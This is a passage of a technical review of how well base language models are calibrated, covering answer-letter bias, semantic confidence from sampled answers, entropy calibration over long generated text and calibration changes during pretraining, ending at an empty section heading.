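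The problem persists in recent small models, even after post-training. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put the right answer to every MMLU question at A, then at B, C and D, with five solved examples in the prompt. The accuracy of the post-trained Qwen3 1.7B varied by 56.9 percentage points between the best and worst positions, compared with 3.4 points for Qwen3 32B. The gap was 6.2 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 19.8 for the 30-billion-parameter mixture of experts, so it did not shrink steadily with size.

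A small model that is poorly calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options may still be calibrated in another format. Nakkiran and colleagues found some base models with a billion parameters or fewer that were calibrated when they answered in their own words.

### Judging their own answers

P(True) also depends on a letter. "(A)" stands for True, so a model that generally prefers "A" would rate every answer as more likely to be true. Kadavath and colleagues used this measure to test whether their four base models could judge their own answers. The tasks were trivia, arithmetic, mathematical word problems, short programs and filling in the missing word of a passage.

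Without solved examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually stayed close to 50%. Calibration improved with size on most of the tasks but remained poor. Even the 52-billion-parameter model gave almost all of its arithmetic answers a P(True) above 50% when its prompt contained only six fixed examples of mixed types, though right answers still tended to get higher values than wrong ones. Twenty examples from the same task made the probabilities reasonably accurate.

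On arithmetic, word problems and programs, the smaller models got almost everything wrong, so a low P(True) on every answer made them look well calibrated. Tasks that small models sometimes get right are better for comparing calibration across sizes.

Each model also judges a different set of answers, which complicates comparisons across sizes. To separate the effect of the model judging from that of the model answering, Kadavath and colleagues had models of each size evaluate answers written by models of every other size. They compared AUROC, which measures discrimination, not calibration. Models of every size were better at judging answers from smaller models, probably because larger models' wrong answers are more plausible.

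Judging its own answers is therefore harder for a larger model. Larger models still did this better than smaller ones, and they were also better judges when all the models evaluated answers from the same source. Kadavath and colleagues also found that the answers a model rated as more than 50% likely to be correct were right more often than its answers overall, and that this gap grew with model size.

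P(True) also became markedly better on the tasks with short answers when the prompt showed five of the model's answers to the same question before the model evaluated one of them. The improvement was smaller on programs and word problems, where each answer is long.

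## Does size still matter when a base model answers in its own words?

Size seems to matter little, at least for recent base models with half a billion parameters or more that answer without reasoning first. Most of the evidence comes from Nakkiran and colleagues, who measured semantic confidence, the share of a model's sampled answers that share the most common meaning. Calibration error was low in both small and large models, whereas in the multiple-choice tests larger base models were usually better calibrated.

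### From fifty answers to one confidence

Nakkiran and colleagues used four sets of questions without answer choices. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, and OpenMathInstruct-2 consists mainly of competition-level mathematics. TriviaQA contains trivia questions, and SimpleQA contains factual questions chosen because they were hard for earlier GPT models. The researchers drew 10,000 questions from each set, or used the whole set if it was smaller.

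The researchers began every prompt with five solved examples in the style they wanted, which was a bare answer, a full sentence or, for mathematics only, step-by-step reasoning followed by an answer. They sampled 50 responses per question at temperature 1, which means drawing each token with exactly the probability the model gives it.

Suppose the question is where Mozart was born, and the 50 responses fall into these groups:

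| Meaning | Responses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Salzburg | 31 | 0.62 |
| Vienna | 14 | 0.28 |
| Prague | 3 | 0.06 |
| Munich | 2 | 0.04 |

Qwen3 14B, the post-trained model that groups the answers, first shortens each sentence to its core answer, so "He was born in Salzburg, Austria" becomes "Salzburg". The semantic confidence here is 0.62, and the base model counts as right because its largest group is correct. If the 31 responses had named Vienna instead, the confidence would still be 0.62, but the base model would count as wrong.

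This confidence measures agreement, so a model that repeats the same mistake 50 times has a confidence of 1. It also depends on the sampling temperature. A temperature of 0.5 squares the token probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. If a model gives 0.7 to one single-token answer and 0.3 to another, the first would appear 84% of the time. A model calibrated at temperature 1 would therefore look overconfident at 0.5.

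### Low error from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters

Nakkiran and colleagues list 28 base models in their appendix, from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. The Gemma models are versions 2 and 3 of Google's open models, which the paper mislabels "Gemini".

| Family | Base models tested |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B, 14B, 32B, 72B |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 1.5B, 7B, 72B |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B |
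| Gemma 2 | 2B, 9B, 27B |
| Gemma 3 | 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B |
| Mistral | 7B (two versions), 24B, Mixtral 8x7B |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B, 70B |

The study includes more than 650 evaluations, but many of them test post-trained models or step-by-step reasoning. At most 224 test base models that answer directly (28 models × four question sets × two styles of direct answer).

Nearly all of those were well calibrated, whether the model gave a bare answer or a sentence. Nakkiran and colleagues plotted each model's calibration error against its accuracy on each set of questions and saw no correlation, though they give no coefficient. They also report that even models with a billion parameters or fewer were calibrated, but only three of the base models are that small.

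Three Qwen3 base models have small calibration errors on OpenMathInstruct-2. The table gives each model's SmoothECE, the version of calibration error without bin edges.

| Qwen3 base model | Bare answer | Full sentence | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.230 |
| 8B | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.203 |
| 14B | 0.030 | 0.024 | 0.202 |

When the models answer directly, the largest of the three is no better calibrated than the smallest. Their errors are already small, and even a perfectly calibrated model could show an error of roughly 0.01 on 10,000 questions by chance, so they have little room to improve. A slight benefit of size would be hard to detect, so this result doesn't rule one out, but it would have little practical value.

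Accuracy is an imperfect proxy for scale because models of very different sizes can be equally accurate. Nakkiran and colleagues wanted one measure to cover parameters, data and compute, and chose accuracy because developers often don't publish how they trained their models. But Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B specialises in mathematics and may match a much larger general model on word problems. A plot against accuracy would put the two side by side and hide any effect of size. The parameter counts were public, so the researchers could have tested for a trend with size within each family. They could not have separated the effect of parameters from that of training data, because most of these families vary in both or don't disclose the data.

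The bare-answer results in mathematics also leave out some responses. Some models, especially Qwen models, reasoned step by step even when the examples showed only a final answer, so Nakkiran and colleagues dropped responses with more than 15 characters on the first line. If small and large models broke the format at different rates, the comparison between sizes covers a larger share of responses for some models than for others.

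Differences in model size and prompting may explain why this finding seems to conflict with the overconfidence that Zhu and colleagues saw when small Pythia models predicted names in Wikipedia. The smallest Pythia model is about a seventh the size of the smallest model here, and the models here are given five solved examples that show what kind of answer comes next.

### How log loss could produce calibrated meanings

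Pretraining lowers log loss on individual tokens without comparing the meanings of whole answers. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that it can still calibrate a model's confidence in those meanings, because a miscalibrated model could reduce its log loss with a simple correction.

Suppose a model has a semantic confidence of 0.7 on many questions but is right on only 60% of them. The correction multiplies the probability of every wording of the leading answer by 0.643, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to one. The leading answer's probability falls from 0.7 to 0.6, because 0.7 × 0.643 = 0.45 and 0.45/(0.45 + 0.30) = 0.6.

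On the 60% of questions where the leading answer is right, log loss rises by ln(0.7/0.6), or 0.154. On the other 40%, the correct answer's probability grows by a third and log loss falls by ln(0.4/0.3), or 0.288. The average saving per question is

0.4 × 0.288 − 0.6 × 0.154 ≈ 0.023.

Nakkiran and colleagues' Theorem 7 generalizes this example. It covers all corrections that raise or lower the probability of the leading answer by an amount that depends only on the semantic confidence. A model is perfectly calibrated in semantic confidence if and only if no such correction would reduce its log loss, a property they call local loss optimality. The model may still be far from the lowest possible log loss, since it could reduce its loss in other ways, such as by learning more facts.

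The theorem holds for any rule that sorts responses into classes, whether by meaning or by first letter. The researchers also prove a version for models that are only nearly calibrated. For log loss, it implies that the best available correction reduces the loss by at least twice the square of the calibration error. In the example, the calibration error is 0.1, so the reduction must be at least 0.02, and the actual reduction is 0.023.

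Correcting a small calibration error reduces the loss very little, because the reduction depends on the square of the error. If the model were right 68% of the time at a confidence of 0.7, the correction would reduce the loss by only about 0.0009 per question. Pretraining therefore puts much weaker pressure on the model to correct an error of 0.02 than an error of 0.1.

### Predicting an answer before writing it

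A language model can apply the correction only by changing the probability of one token at a time. It has to start with the first token, before it has produced an answer. Nakkiran and colleagues derive the change each token needs:

new probability ∝ old probability × (1 + (m − 1) × g).

Here m is the multiplier for the leading answer, 0.643 in the example, and g is the probability that a response continuing with this token will end up giving the leading answer. If the leading answer is Salzburg, three possible first tokens might change as follows:

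| First token | g | Factor | Change after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Salzburg" | 1 | 0.643 | falls by 14% |
| "He" | 0.7 | 0.750 | none |
| "Vienna" | 0 | 1 | rises by 33% |

A sentence that starts with "He" can still name either city, so the correction comes only at the city's name. To make these changes, the model needs good estimates of g throughout the response and the overall semantic confidence from the start. It only has to predict its own likely answer, whether or not that answer is true.

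Theorem 10 proves that a model with these estimates could make the correction with a small amount of extra computation, but not that pretraining would find that computation. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pretraining removes any error that is easy for the model to learn to correct. They cite a related theorem as partial support. Roughly, if small networks can represent a set of corrections, then none of those corrections can improve the lowest-loss network in a family of slightly larger ones. Real pretraining doesn't search a whole family of networks for the lowest loss, so the assumption remains a conjecture.

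The argument also assumes that the test questions resemble the training text. This is plausible for trivia and school mathematics because pretraining data is so broad. Nakkiran and colleagues expect that the assumption could fail on TruthfulQA, whose questions target common misconceptions. The theory covers only the model's most likely answer. Calibrating the probabilities of all possible answers would require too many corrections for a model to learn.

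If the theory is right, it explains why large image classifiers could be badly calibrated while base language models are not. Developers of image classifiers care mostly about the error rate and often keep training after log loss on new images has begun to rise. Language model developers watch log loss on new text closely and stop before it rises. Nakkiran and colleagues offer this as an interpretation and didn't train models to test it.

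Among three related 7-billion-parameter Mistral models, the base model and one trained further to imitate example responses were better calibrated than the third, which had additional training on preferences between pairs of responses. Base training and imitation training both lower log loss, while the preference objective does not guarantee calibration. This result fits the theory, although it comes from one base model and its descendants.

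### A test on five sizes of Qwen2.5

According to the theory, a base model should be calibrated if it can easily learn to predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone. Researchers can check this prediction without knowing the right answers.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested this on GSM8K with Qwen2.5 base models of 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. They collected 50 responses per question from each model and kept only the final answers, both right and wrong. They then trained the model to give these answers without reasoning first, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. If the original model had reasoned for ten lines and concluded "72", the adapted model was trained to output "72" immediately.

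The researchers then measured each adapted model's log loss when predicting the original model's answers to 2,000 new questions. Even a perfect predictor would have some loss, because the original model gives varying answers to the same question. They subtracted this unavoidable loss, so a remaining gap of zero means the adapted model learned the distribution exactly. With five model sizes and three response styles, they had 15 gaps to compare with the original models' calibration errors.

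Models with small gaps were well calibrated, as the theory predicts. The models with large gaps and large errors were those that reasoned step by step and the 0.5-billion-parameter model that answered in full sentences without such reasoning.

That last case is an exception to the claim that base models are calibrated at every size, and it suggests how size could matter. The theory doesn't explicitly include parameter count, but a very small model may be worse at predicting how its own sentence will end. One model on one set of questions can't show how small a model has to be for this to matter. Most of the spread among the test's 15 points comes from the difference between direct answers and reasoning, so the test supports the theory's account of response style better than it supports any claim about size.

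### Why reasoning makes base models underconfident

On both mathematics sets, base models that reasoned step by step were underconfident. For the three Qwen3 models in the earlier table, reasoning raised the calibration error from about 0.02 or 0.03 to at least 0.20, and the 14-billion-parameter model was hardly better calibrated than the 4-billion-parameter one.

This happens because incorrect reasoning leads to many different wrong answers. Suppose a model solves a problem 50 times, and 26 of the solutions end in the correct answer, 72. The other 24 end in many different numbers, none of which appears more than four times. The most common answer is right, but its share, which is taken as the model's confidence, is only 0.52. If most problems go this way, the model will be right on nearly all of them with a confidence of around 0.5. Nakkiran and colleagues saw this pattern on GSM8K, where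 the most common answer was almost always correct but often had only a weak lead.

Theorem 7 still applies to these models. Because they are miscalibrated, some correction must lower their log loss, and here it would give more probability to solutions that end in the leading answer. But to make this correction, the model would have to predict from the start which answer most of its solutions will reach, and how many will reach it. On a hard problem it can't, because it needs the reasoning to find the answer. Nakkiran and colleagues give the same explanation in the abstract of the paper's ICLR 2026 version.

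The same base models were calibrated on the same problems when they had to answer immediately, even though immediate answers are often wrong, so the underconfidence is not a general weakness in mathematics. Reasoning makes the most common answer more accurate but does not increase agreement among the individual solutions as much.

Size has no clear effect in this setting either. Among all the underconfident combinations of model and response style, including some with post-trained models, calibration error was mostly unrelated to accuracy. It tended to fall only when accuracy approached 100%, and Nakkiran and colleagues are not sure this pattern is robust.

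### Objections and related tests from 2026

Using the same 50 responses both to choose the leading answer and to measure its share overstates confidence on average, as Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*. If a model gives two answers with equal probability, one will usually lead by chance in any 50 responses. The leader's share averages about 0.556, although its true probability is 0.5.

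Wang and colleagues' alternative uses 25 responses to choose the answer and the other 25 to measure its share. They tried both methods on five post-trained commercial models and three sets of questions. The split version gave a lower calibration error in all 15 comparisons, by 0.006 to 0.020. A lower figure isn't always more accurate, because the split version has a bias of its own. With only 25 responses, it sometimes picks an answer other than the model's most probable one, and that answer's share is then too low. As the researchers increased the number of responses, the two estimates moved towards each other from opposite sides.

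A bias of up to 0.02 is trivial for the commercial models, whose errors ranged from 0.17 to 0.69, but it could be as large as the entire error measured in the base models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested. The bias is greatest when the top two answers are nearly tied, which probably happens more often with weaker models. It could therefore create or hide a slight trend in calibration with model size, but it is too small to hide a large one. Wang and colleagues tested no base models, so the size of the bias for those models is unknown.

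Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) did find in *BaseCal* that calibration improved with size on free-form questions, but they used a different kind of confidence. A post-trained Qwen2.5 model answered TriviaQA questions, and confidence was the average probability that the base model of the same size assigned to the tokens in each answer.

| Qwen2.5 size | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.112 | 0.179 |
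| 14B | 0.066 | 0.167 |
| 32B | 0.054 | 0.162 |
| 72B | 0.044 | 0.140 |

Tan and colleagues attribute the improvement to better calibration in the larger base models. Their experiment can't isolate that cause, because the post-trained model that wrote the answers also got larger. As with Tao and colleagues' measure, predictable wording can keep the average high when the answer is wrong, so ECE may fall simply because larger models are right more often. In "The capital of France is Lyon", a base model might give the first five words probabilities between 0.90 and 0.99 and "Lyon" only 0.05, but the average would still be about 0.81.

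The same measure worked poorly on harder questions. Base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 2 families had errors between 0.027 and 0.112 on TriviaQA, but between 0.16 and 0.32 on three other sets of factual questions. Nakkiran and colleagues, however, found base models calibrated even on SimpleQA, which was designed to be hard. The two studies share only TriviaQA, so the difference could come from the questions as well as from the measure. Tan and colleagues do confirm the earlier finding that base models are better calibrated than their post-trained versions on free-form trivia.

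A model whose answers have calibrated frequencies may still be unable to report those frequencies. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked six base models to state their confidence in each option of an MMLU question as a percentage, ECE ranged from 0.17 to 0.52. The larger model did better in the Llama and Qwen families and worse in the Gemma family. Confidence stated in phrases such as "somewhat high" gave errors between 0.27 and 0.41, and the larger model did slightly better in all three families. These results don't test answers in the models' own words, because the models judged listed options. They show that asking a base model once for its confidence can't replace the repeated sampling that Nakkiran and colleagues found to be well calibrated.

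## Does a larger model stay calibrated over long generated text?

Base models' short answers are about equally well calibrated at every size, but the models become too uncertain when they write at length. The problem is smaller in larger models when they write code, but barely smaller when they write prose. Most of the evidence comes from *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025), which tested 19 base models with 410 million to 72 billion parameters.

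### Comparing uncertainty with log loss

Researchers can't simply mark a long passage right or wrong, because it has no single correct version. In *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019) instead compared a model's entropy while it generates text with its log loss on text that people wrote. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. It is the average negative log probability of the tokens the model might produce, weighted by their probabilities. If two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, the entropy is 0.69 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. If one has a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.01, the entropy is 0.06 nats.

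A model is entropy calibrated if

average entropy per token of its own text = average log loss per token on human text.

Both sides average −log p, one over text generated by the model and the other over text written by people. They would be equal if the model's probabilities matched human writing exactly. The calibration error is the difference between them.

Braverman and colleagues found that the base model GPT-2 had a log loss of about 3.2 nats per token on human text, while its long generated passages had an entropy of about 4.1, a large mismatch of 0.9. This log loss is equivalent to guessing among about 24 equally likely tokens, and this entropy to choosing among about 61. Entropy also exceeded log loss in the other three models they tested.

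Text with too much entropy is incoherent, and text with too little is repetitive or copied. Cao and colleagues printed excerpts from the base model Qwen2.5 14B, and those with about 2.5 nats of entropy per token read like ordinary encyclopedia prose. One with 7.6 nats was a string of random characters, and one with 0.07 was a fluent summary of an episode of *The Office*.

Entropy calibration is a weaker requirement than answer calibration because it compares only overall averages, so opposite errors on different prompts can cancel out. It also doesn't measure whether the text is true, so a passage full of wrong dates can have the right entropy.

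### How small errors build up

Researchers measure log loss by having the model predict each token from text that a person wrote, but when the model generates text, it predicts each token from its own earlier output. If it produces an odd token, the context no longer resembles the training text. The next prediction becomes less certain, which makes another odd token more likely.

Braverman and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which a model imitates human writing perfectly except that at every step it has a 0.1% chance of switching permanently to random words. Its log loss on human text is only about 0.001 nats per token worse than a perfect model's. But by the end of a 1,000-token passage, it has a 63% chance of having switched. If its normal entropy is 3 nats and its vocabulary has 50,000 words, its average entropy over the passage is about 5.9 nats. A low log loss therefore doesn't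 guarantee that long generated passages will be stable.

Real base models drift more gradually. In Cao and colleagues' plots, entropy starts close to the log loss and rises as the passage continues, while log loss on human text stays flat or falls slightly.

Studies of correctness have found a similar pattern, although they don't focus on base models. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found that models made more mistakes when the context contained their own earlier mistakes, and that increasing model size alone didn't reduce the effect. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) reports that accuracy is higher early in a long output, and that early errors predict later ones. That association is weaker evidence that errors accumulate, since a hard question could cause both the early and the late errors.

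### Nineteen base models on prose and code

Cao and colleagues tested five sizes of Pythia, three of Llama 2, four of Llama 3 and seven of Qwen2.5. They used three collections of human text:

- WikiText-103 consists of Wikipedia articles.
- WritingPrompts consists of stories that people wrote in response to prompts on Reddit.
- CodeContests consists of solutions to programming problems.

Each model received the first 128 tokens of a human text, along with the story prompt or programming problem where there was one, and continued it for up to 1,024 tokens. The researchers used 5,000 examples from each collection and sampled from the models' unmodified probabilities. For each family and collection, they then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of calibration error against the logarithm of model size. The slope b is the scaling exponent, so that

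calibration error ∝ (number of parameters)^b.

An exponent of zero means that error doesn't change with model size, and a more negative exponent means that error falls faster as size grows. The straight lines fit fairly well. The table gives the approximate exponents and what they imply.

| Base model families | Human text | Exponent | Change in error at ten times the size | Growth in size needed to cut error tenfold |
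|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, Llama 2 | WikiText-103 | 0.0 | none | no size is enough |
| Pythia, Llama 2 | WritingPrompts | 0.0 | none | no size is enough |
| Pythia, Llama 2 | CodeContests | −0.2 | falls by 37% | 100,000 times |
| Llama 3, Qwen2.5 | WikiText-103 | −0.13 | falls by 26% | 50 million times |
| Llama 3, Qwen2.5 | WritingPrompts | −0.13 | falls by 26% | 50 million times |
| Llama 3, Qwen2.5 | CodeContests | −0.35 | falls by 55% | 700 times |

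At an exponent of −0.10, cutting error tenfold would require a 10¹⁰-fold increase in scale, because (10¹⁰)^−0.10 = 0.1. A model with 7 billion parameters would have to grow to 7 × 10¹⁹ parameters. If the training data grew by the same factor, training compute would rise 10²⁰-fold.

Larger models are noticeably better calibrated within the range of sizes that developers build, at least in the newer families. The largest Qwen2.5 model has 144 times as many parameters as the smallest. An exponent of −0.13 implies that its error on prose is about half the smallest model's, and an exponent of −0.35 implies that its error on code is about a fifth. In the older families, larger models have lower loss on human prose and lower entropy in their own prose, but the difference between that loss and entropy stays about the same.

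The differences between families are less certain than the difference between prose and code. Each Llama 2 line is based on three models, and each Llama 3 line on four. Cao and colleagues suspect that newer families do better because developers now finish pretraining on cleaner, less varied text. They can't check this, because Pythia is the only one of the four families whose training data are public. Better data and larger size could both contribute to the improvement, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

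### Why rare tokens might slow progress

Cao and colleagues explain the slow improvement with a simplified model of language that learns by counting m training tokens. The tokens are drawn from a distribution in which the i-th most common token has a probability proportional to 1/i^α. A small α gives the distribution a heavy tail, meaning that rare tokens together make up a large share of the text. The hundredth most common token is a hundredth as frequent as the most common one when α = 1, and a ten-thousandth as frequent when α = 2.

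The simplified model generates by drawing tokens in proportion to its counts. If it ever produces a token that it saw only once in training, it derails, and its entropy is higher by a constant C for the rest of the passage. Let q be the probability of producing such a token at any one step. After t steps, the chance of having derailed is about qt as long as that chance is small, so

entropy at step t ≈ normal entropy + qtC.

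Entropy therefore rises steadily through the passage, at a rate proportional to q. To find how q depends on the amount of training data, consider how many different tokens appear exactly once among m. The token of rank i should appear about m/i^α times, ignoring a constant. This expected count is close to one when i is close to m^(1/α). Much more common tokens appear many times, and much rarer ones usually don't appear at all. The number seen exactly once therefore grows in proportion to m^(1/α). Each accounts for 1/m of the training text, which gives

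q ∝ m^(1/α) / m = m^(1/α − 1).

Ten times as much data reduces q by about 19% when α = 1.1 (an exponent of −0.09) and by about 68% when α = 2 (an exponent of −0.5). More data makes some rare tokens familiar, but it also introduces new rare tokens, which nearly replace the old ones when the tail is heavy.

Cao and colleagues estimated α from the 5,000 most common tokens in each collection and got 0.918 for WikiText-103, 1.114 for WritingPrompts and 1.5 for CodeContests. With these values, the formula predicts exponents of 0.089, −0.10 and −0.33, fairly close to the measured ones. The WikiText-103 prediction is best read as "about zero", because the derivation assumes an unlimited vocabulary, and the probabilities over such a vocabulary can't sum to one when α is below 1.

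This agreement is suggestive, but it rests on only three collections, two of which gave nearly the same result. Applying the theory to real models also requires an extra assumption, because they see almost every token in their vocabulary many times. Cao and colleagues assume that ideas and facts have a similarly heavy tail, so that a model always knows some of them from a single example, but they measured α only for tokens.

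Another difficulty is that m counts training tokens, while the fitted lines use parameters. The two are interchangeable only if developers increase them in proportion. Every Pythia model was trained on the same text, including the same rare tokens, so the formula by itself predicts no change in error across the family. That fits the flat result on prose but doesn't explain any improvement on code.

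### Studies in which uncertainty falls

Two other studies found that base models usually become less uncertain as they write. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, tested Llama 2 and Llama 3 models and found that entropy per token tended to fall over a passage in both base and post-trained models. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, also found declining entropy in base models with 8 to 12 billion parameters from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. Longer outputs had lower entropy per token in 11 of their 12 combinations of base model and task, although the link was negligible in one of the 11.

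Their sampling methods probably explain much of the conflict. Yang and colleagues sampled only from the most likely tokens that together held 90% of the probability, and Cheng and colleagues sampled only from the 100 most likely. Both rules exclude the improbable tokens that, according to Cao and colleagues, start a breakdown. If such tokens hold 2% of the probability at each step, unrestricted sampling will produce about 20 of them in 1,000 tokens.

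Truncation may not be the whole explanation, because Cheng and colleagues' findings held when they estimated entropy over the 5,000 most likely tokens. Their averages at later positions also include only outputs that had not yet ended, and repetitive outputs may run longer than normal ones. Neither study compared entropy with log loss on human text, so neither shows whether the models became overconfident.

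Yang and colleagues also tested an assumption behind the rare-token theory. They replaced the beginning of a model's output with random tokens and let it continue. Entropy jumped, as the theory predicts after an unfamiliar token, but then fell as the model continued. Real models can therefore recover some of their certainty, at least under truncated sampling, whereas the theory's simplified model never does.

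### Calibrating without losing diversity

Developers usually prevent breakdowns by excluding unlikely tokens or lowering the sampling temperature. Cao and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.95 down to 0.8 on the base models and found that lower temperatures reduced entropy but raised log loss on human text. They treat log loss as a measure of diversity, because a model can keep it low only by giving reasonable probability to the wide range of things people write. The temperature that removed the calibration error was similar for small and large models. Instruction tuning also generally lowered entropy and raised log loss, though the Llama 3 results were anomalous, possibly because of a technical fault.

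Braverman and colleagues had already proved that a model's entropy can, in principle, be matched to its log loss without making log loss worse. Their method raises the probability of every complete passage to the same power and rescales the results to sum to one. Rescaling requires a sum over every possible passage, and there are far too many passages to compute it.

Cao and colleagues proved that a method with a manageable number of steps can achieve the same goal. It adjusts each candidate token according to its future entropy, the total uncertainty the model would face in the rest of the passage if it chose that token:

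new probability ∝ p^(1 + a) × exp(−a × future entropy).

The method chooses a separate value of a for each position to minimise log loss. Suppose two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, a is 0.05, and the future entropy is 200 nats after the first token and 210 after the second. The adjustment multiplies the second token's weight by exp(−0.5), or 0.61, relative to the first, so their probabilities become 0.62 and 0.38. Truncation removes tokens for being rare, whereas this method also accounts for whether a token is likely to lead to unstable text.

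The proof assumes that another model can learn to predict future entropy accurately, which Cao and colleagues didn't test. If it can, the remaining calibration error per token is at most about twice the average prediction error, plus a small term for imperfect fitting. Log loss would also be no higher than before. The method is impractical because it needs a separate predictor for every position and every candidate token, or about 51 million predictors for 1,024 positions and a vocabulary of 50,000.

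An approximation that looks only a few tokens ahead takes less compute. In *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, Ahmed and Singh (2026) estimated entropy over the next four tokens and skipped candidates that had no chance of being chosen. The entropy of the resulting text followed its target much more closely than under standard truncation methods, and the stories were more varied than those from every standard method except high-temperature sampling, which produced gibberish. Their experiments compare ways of sampling from a model, so they don't show whether larger base models need less correction.

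## How does calibration change during pretraining?

In the base model that researchers have followed most closely, next-token probabilities became well calibrated early in pretraining and stayed that way while accuracy kept rising. Calibration on facts and multiple-choice questions took longer to improve. In a separate experiment with a small training set, calibration worsened slightly during training.

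### Calibrated on word frequencies alone

A model can be calibrated even when it has learned almost nothing. Suppose "the" makes up 5% of all words, and a model has learned only how often each word occurs. It gives "the" a probability of 5% at every position, whatever came before. Because "the" is the most common word, it is always the model's top answer, and that answer is right 5% of the time. The model's confidence equals its accuracy, so its ECE is zero. Its AUROC is 0.5 because its confidence never varies.

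Now suppose the model also takes the previous word into account, and "the" follows "of" 30% of the time. After "of", it gives "the" 30% and is right 30% of the time, so it is still calibrated. The same holds for any amount of context, provided that

probability the model gives a word = how often that word follows the part of the context the model uses.

A model that uses little context can already be calibrated. For example, its answers are right 30% of the time when its confidence is 0.3. Using more context makes it more accurate and helps it separate right answers from wrong ones, but expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't have to fall as it learns, because it was calibrated to begin with.

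Even an untrained model can have a low ECE on ordinary text. If it spreads its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens, its confidence is 0.002% and it is almost never right, so its confidence is close to its accuracy.

### Word frequencies first, context later

Early in pretraining, language models learn to predict words according to how often they occur. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) compared models' predictions during training with the frequencies of single words and word pairs. The predictions first moved towards the single-word frequencies, then towards the pair frequencies, and later away from both as the models used more context.

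*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) identifies when this happens in Pythia. The study used five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with five training runs per size that differed only in random seed.

| Training step | Next-token predictions |
|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Almost uniform over the vocabulary |
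| 16 to 256 | Move towards word frequencies, with little use of context |
| 256 to 2,000 | Begin to use context, and differ more between runs |
| After 2,000 | Become more alike between runs again, except in the smallest models |

Language models seem to learn word statistics in the same order across architectures, training datasets and sizes. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, examined 1,418 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, covering three architectures and two training datasets. In all of them, predictions correlated most strongly with single-word frequencies early in training, and correlations with the frequencies of longer word sequences peaked later. Larger models also moved further away from single-word frequencies by the end of training.

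These three studies show that models pass through a stage in which they could be calibrated despite having learned very little. None of the studies measured calibration, so they don't show how well calibrated models are at that stage.

### One Pythia model from step 256 to step 143,000

Zhu and colleagues measured calibration during pretraining on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, using the same three tests they ran on all eight model sizes. They tested checkpoints at steps 256 and 512, at each doubling from step 2,000 to step 128,000, and at the final step, 143,000. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), who built the models, report in *Pythia* that each step processes about 2.1 million tokens. The step-256 checkpoint had been trained on about 0.5 billion tokens, and the last one on 300 billion. By the usual estimate, the whole run took about 2.5 × 10²¹ operations, 560 times as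 many as the first 256 steps.

On ordinary text, accuracy and calibration both improved markedly at the start. ECE then stayed low and roughly flat while accuracy kept improving. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a model can be well calibrated long before it has finished learning, as one would expect from the word-frequency example.

That example doesn't explain the early drop in ECE, because a model that reproduced word frequencies exactly would have no calibration error to begin with. The drop may instead come from models learning to use context. Fehlauer and colleagues found that in smaller Pythia models, the word-frequency stage ends at about step 256, and models are starting to use context at step 512. A model at that point might overestimate how much the previous word reveals, for example by giving "the" 40% after "of" when the true figure is 30%. A simple correction would lower its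 log loss, so pretraining should soon remove the error. Testing Pythia's earlier checkpoints, saved at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128, would show whether ECE starts low, rises as the model begins to use context, and then falls.

The model did much worse on the names in Wikipedia passages. Before step 1,000, almost none of its answers were right at any level of confidence. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to parameters still close to their random starting values. But the smaller Pythia models already reproduced word frequencies by step 256, so their predictions were far from random.

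Part of the failure probably comes from the test, which uses only positions where a name comes next, so common words such as "the" are always wrong. Training affected calibration more on this test than on ordinary text, but, as in the comparison of model sizes, some of the improvement may have come from better use of context rather than from stored facts.

Pretraining also leaves predictions least settled for rare words. Fehlauer and colleagues found that runs with different random seeds disagreed more about infrequent tokens at the end of training than at the beginning. This shows that these models' predictions for rare words, including many names, depend partly on chance. It doesn't show that the models are miscalibrated, since two models that use different parts of the context can disagree and both be calibrated.

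On MMLU, accuracy barely rose during training while ECE kept falling until the last checkpoint. Zhu and colleagues saw the same pattern when they compared model sizes. A weaker preference for one answer letter could again explain it.

These results all come from one training run of one 1.4-billion-parameter model. Biderman and colleagues found that, after step 65,000, Pythia models with at least 2.8 billion parameters became more or less accurate on a task depending on how often its terms occurred in the training text. Smaller models largely lacked this pattern, so the 1.4-billion-parameter model may not show how calibration on facts develops in larger ones.

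Experiments on artificial text provide a little supporting evidence. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) trained models on strings generated by fixed grammatical rules. ECE fell during pretraining, and adding labels that described the source of the training strings made no significant difference.

### The rise at the last checkpoint

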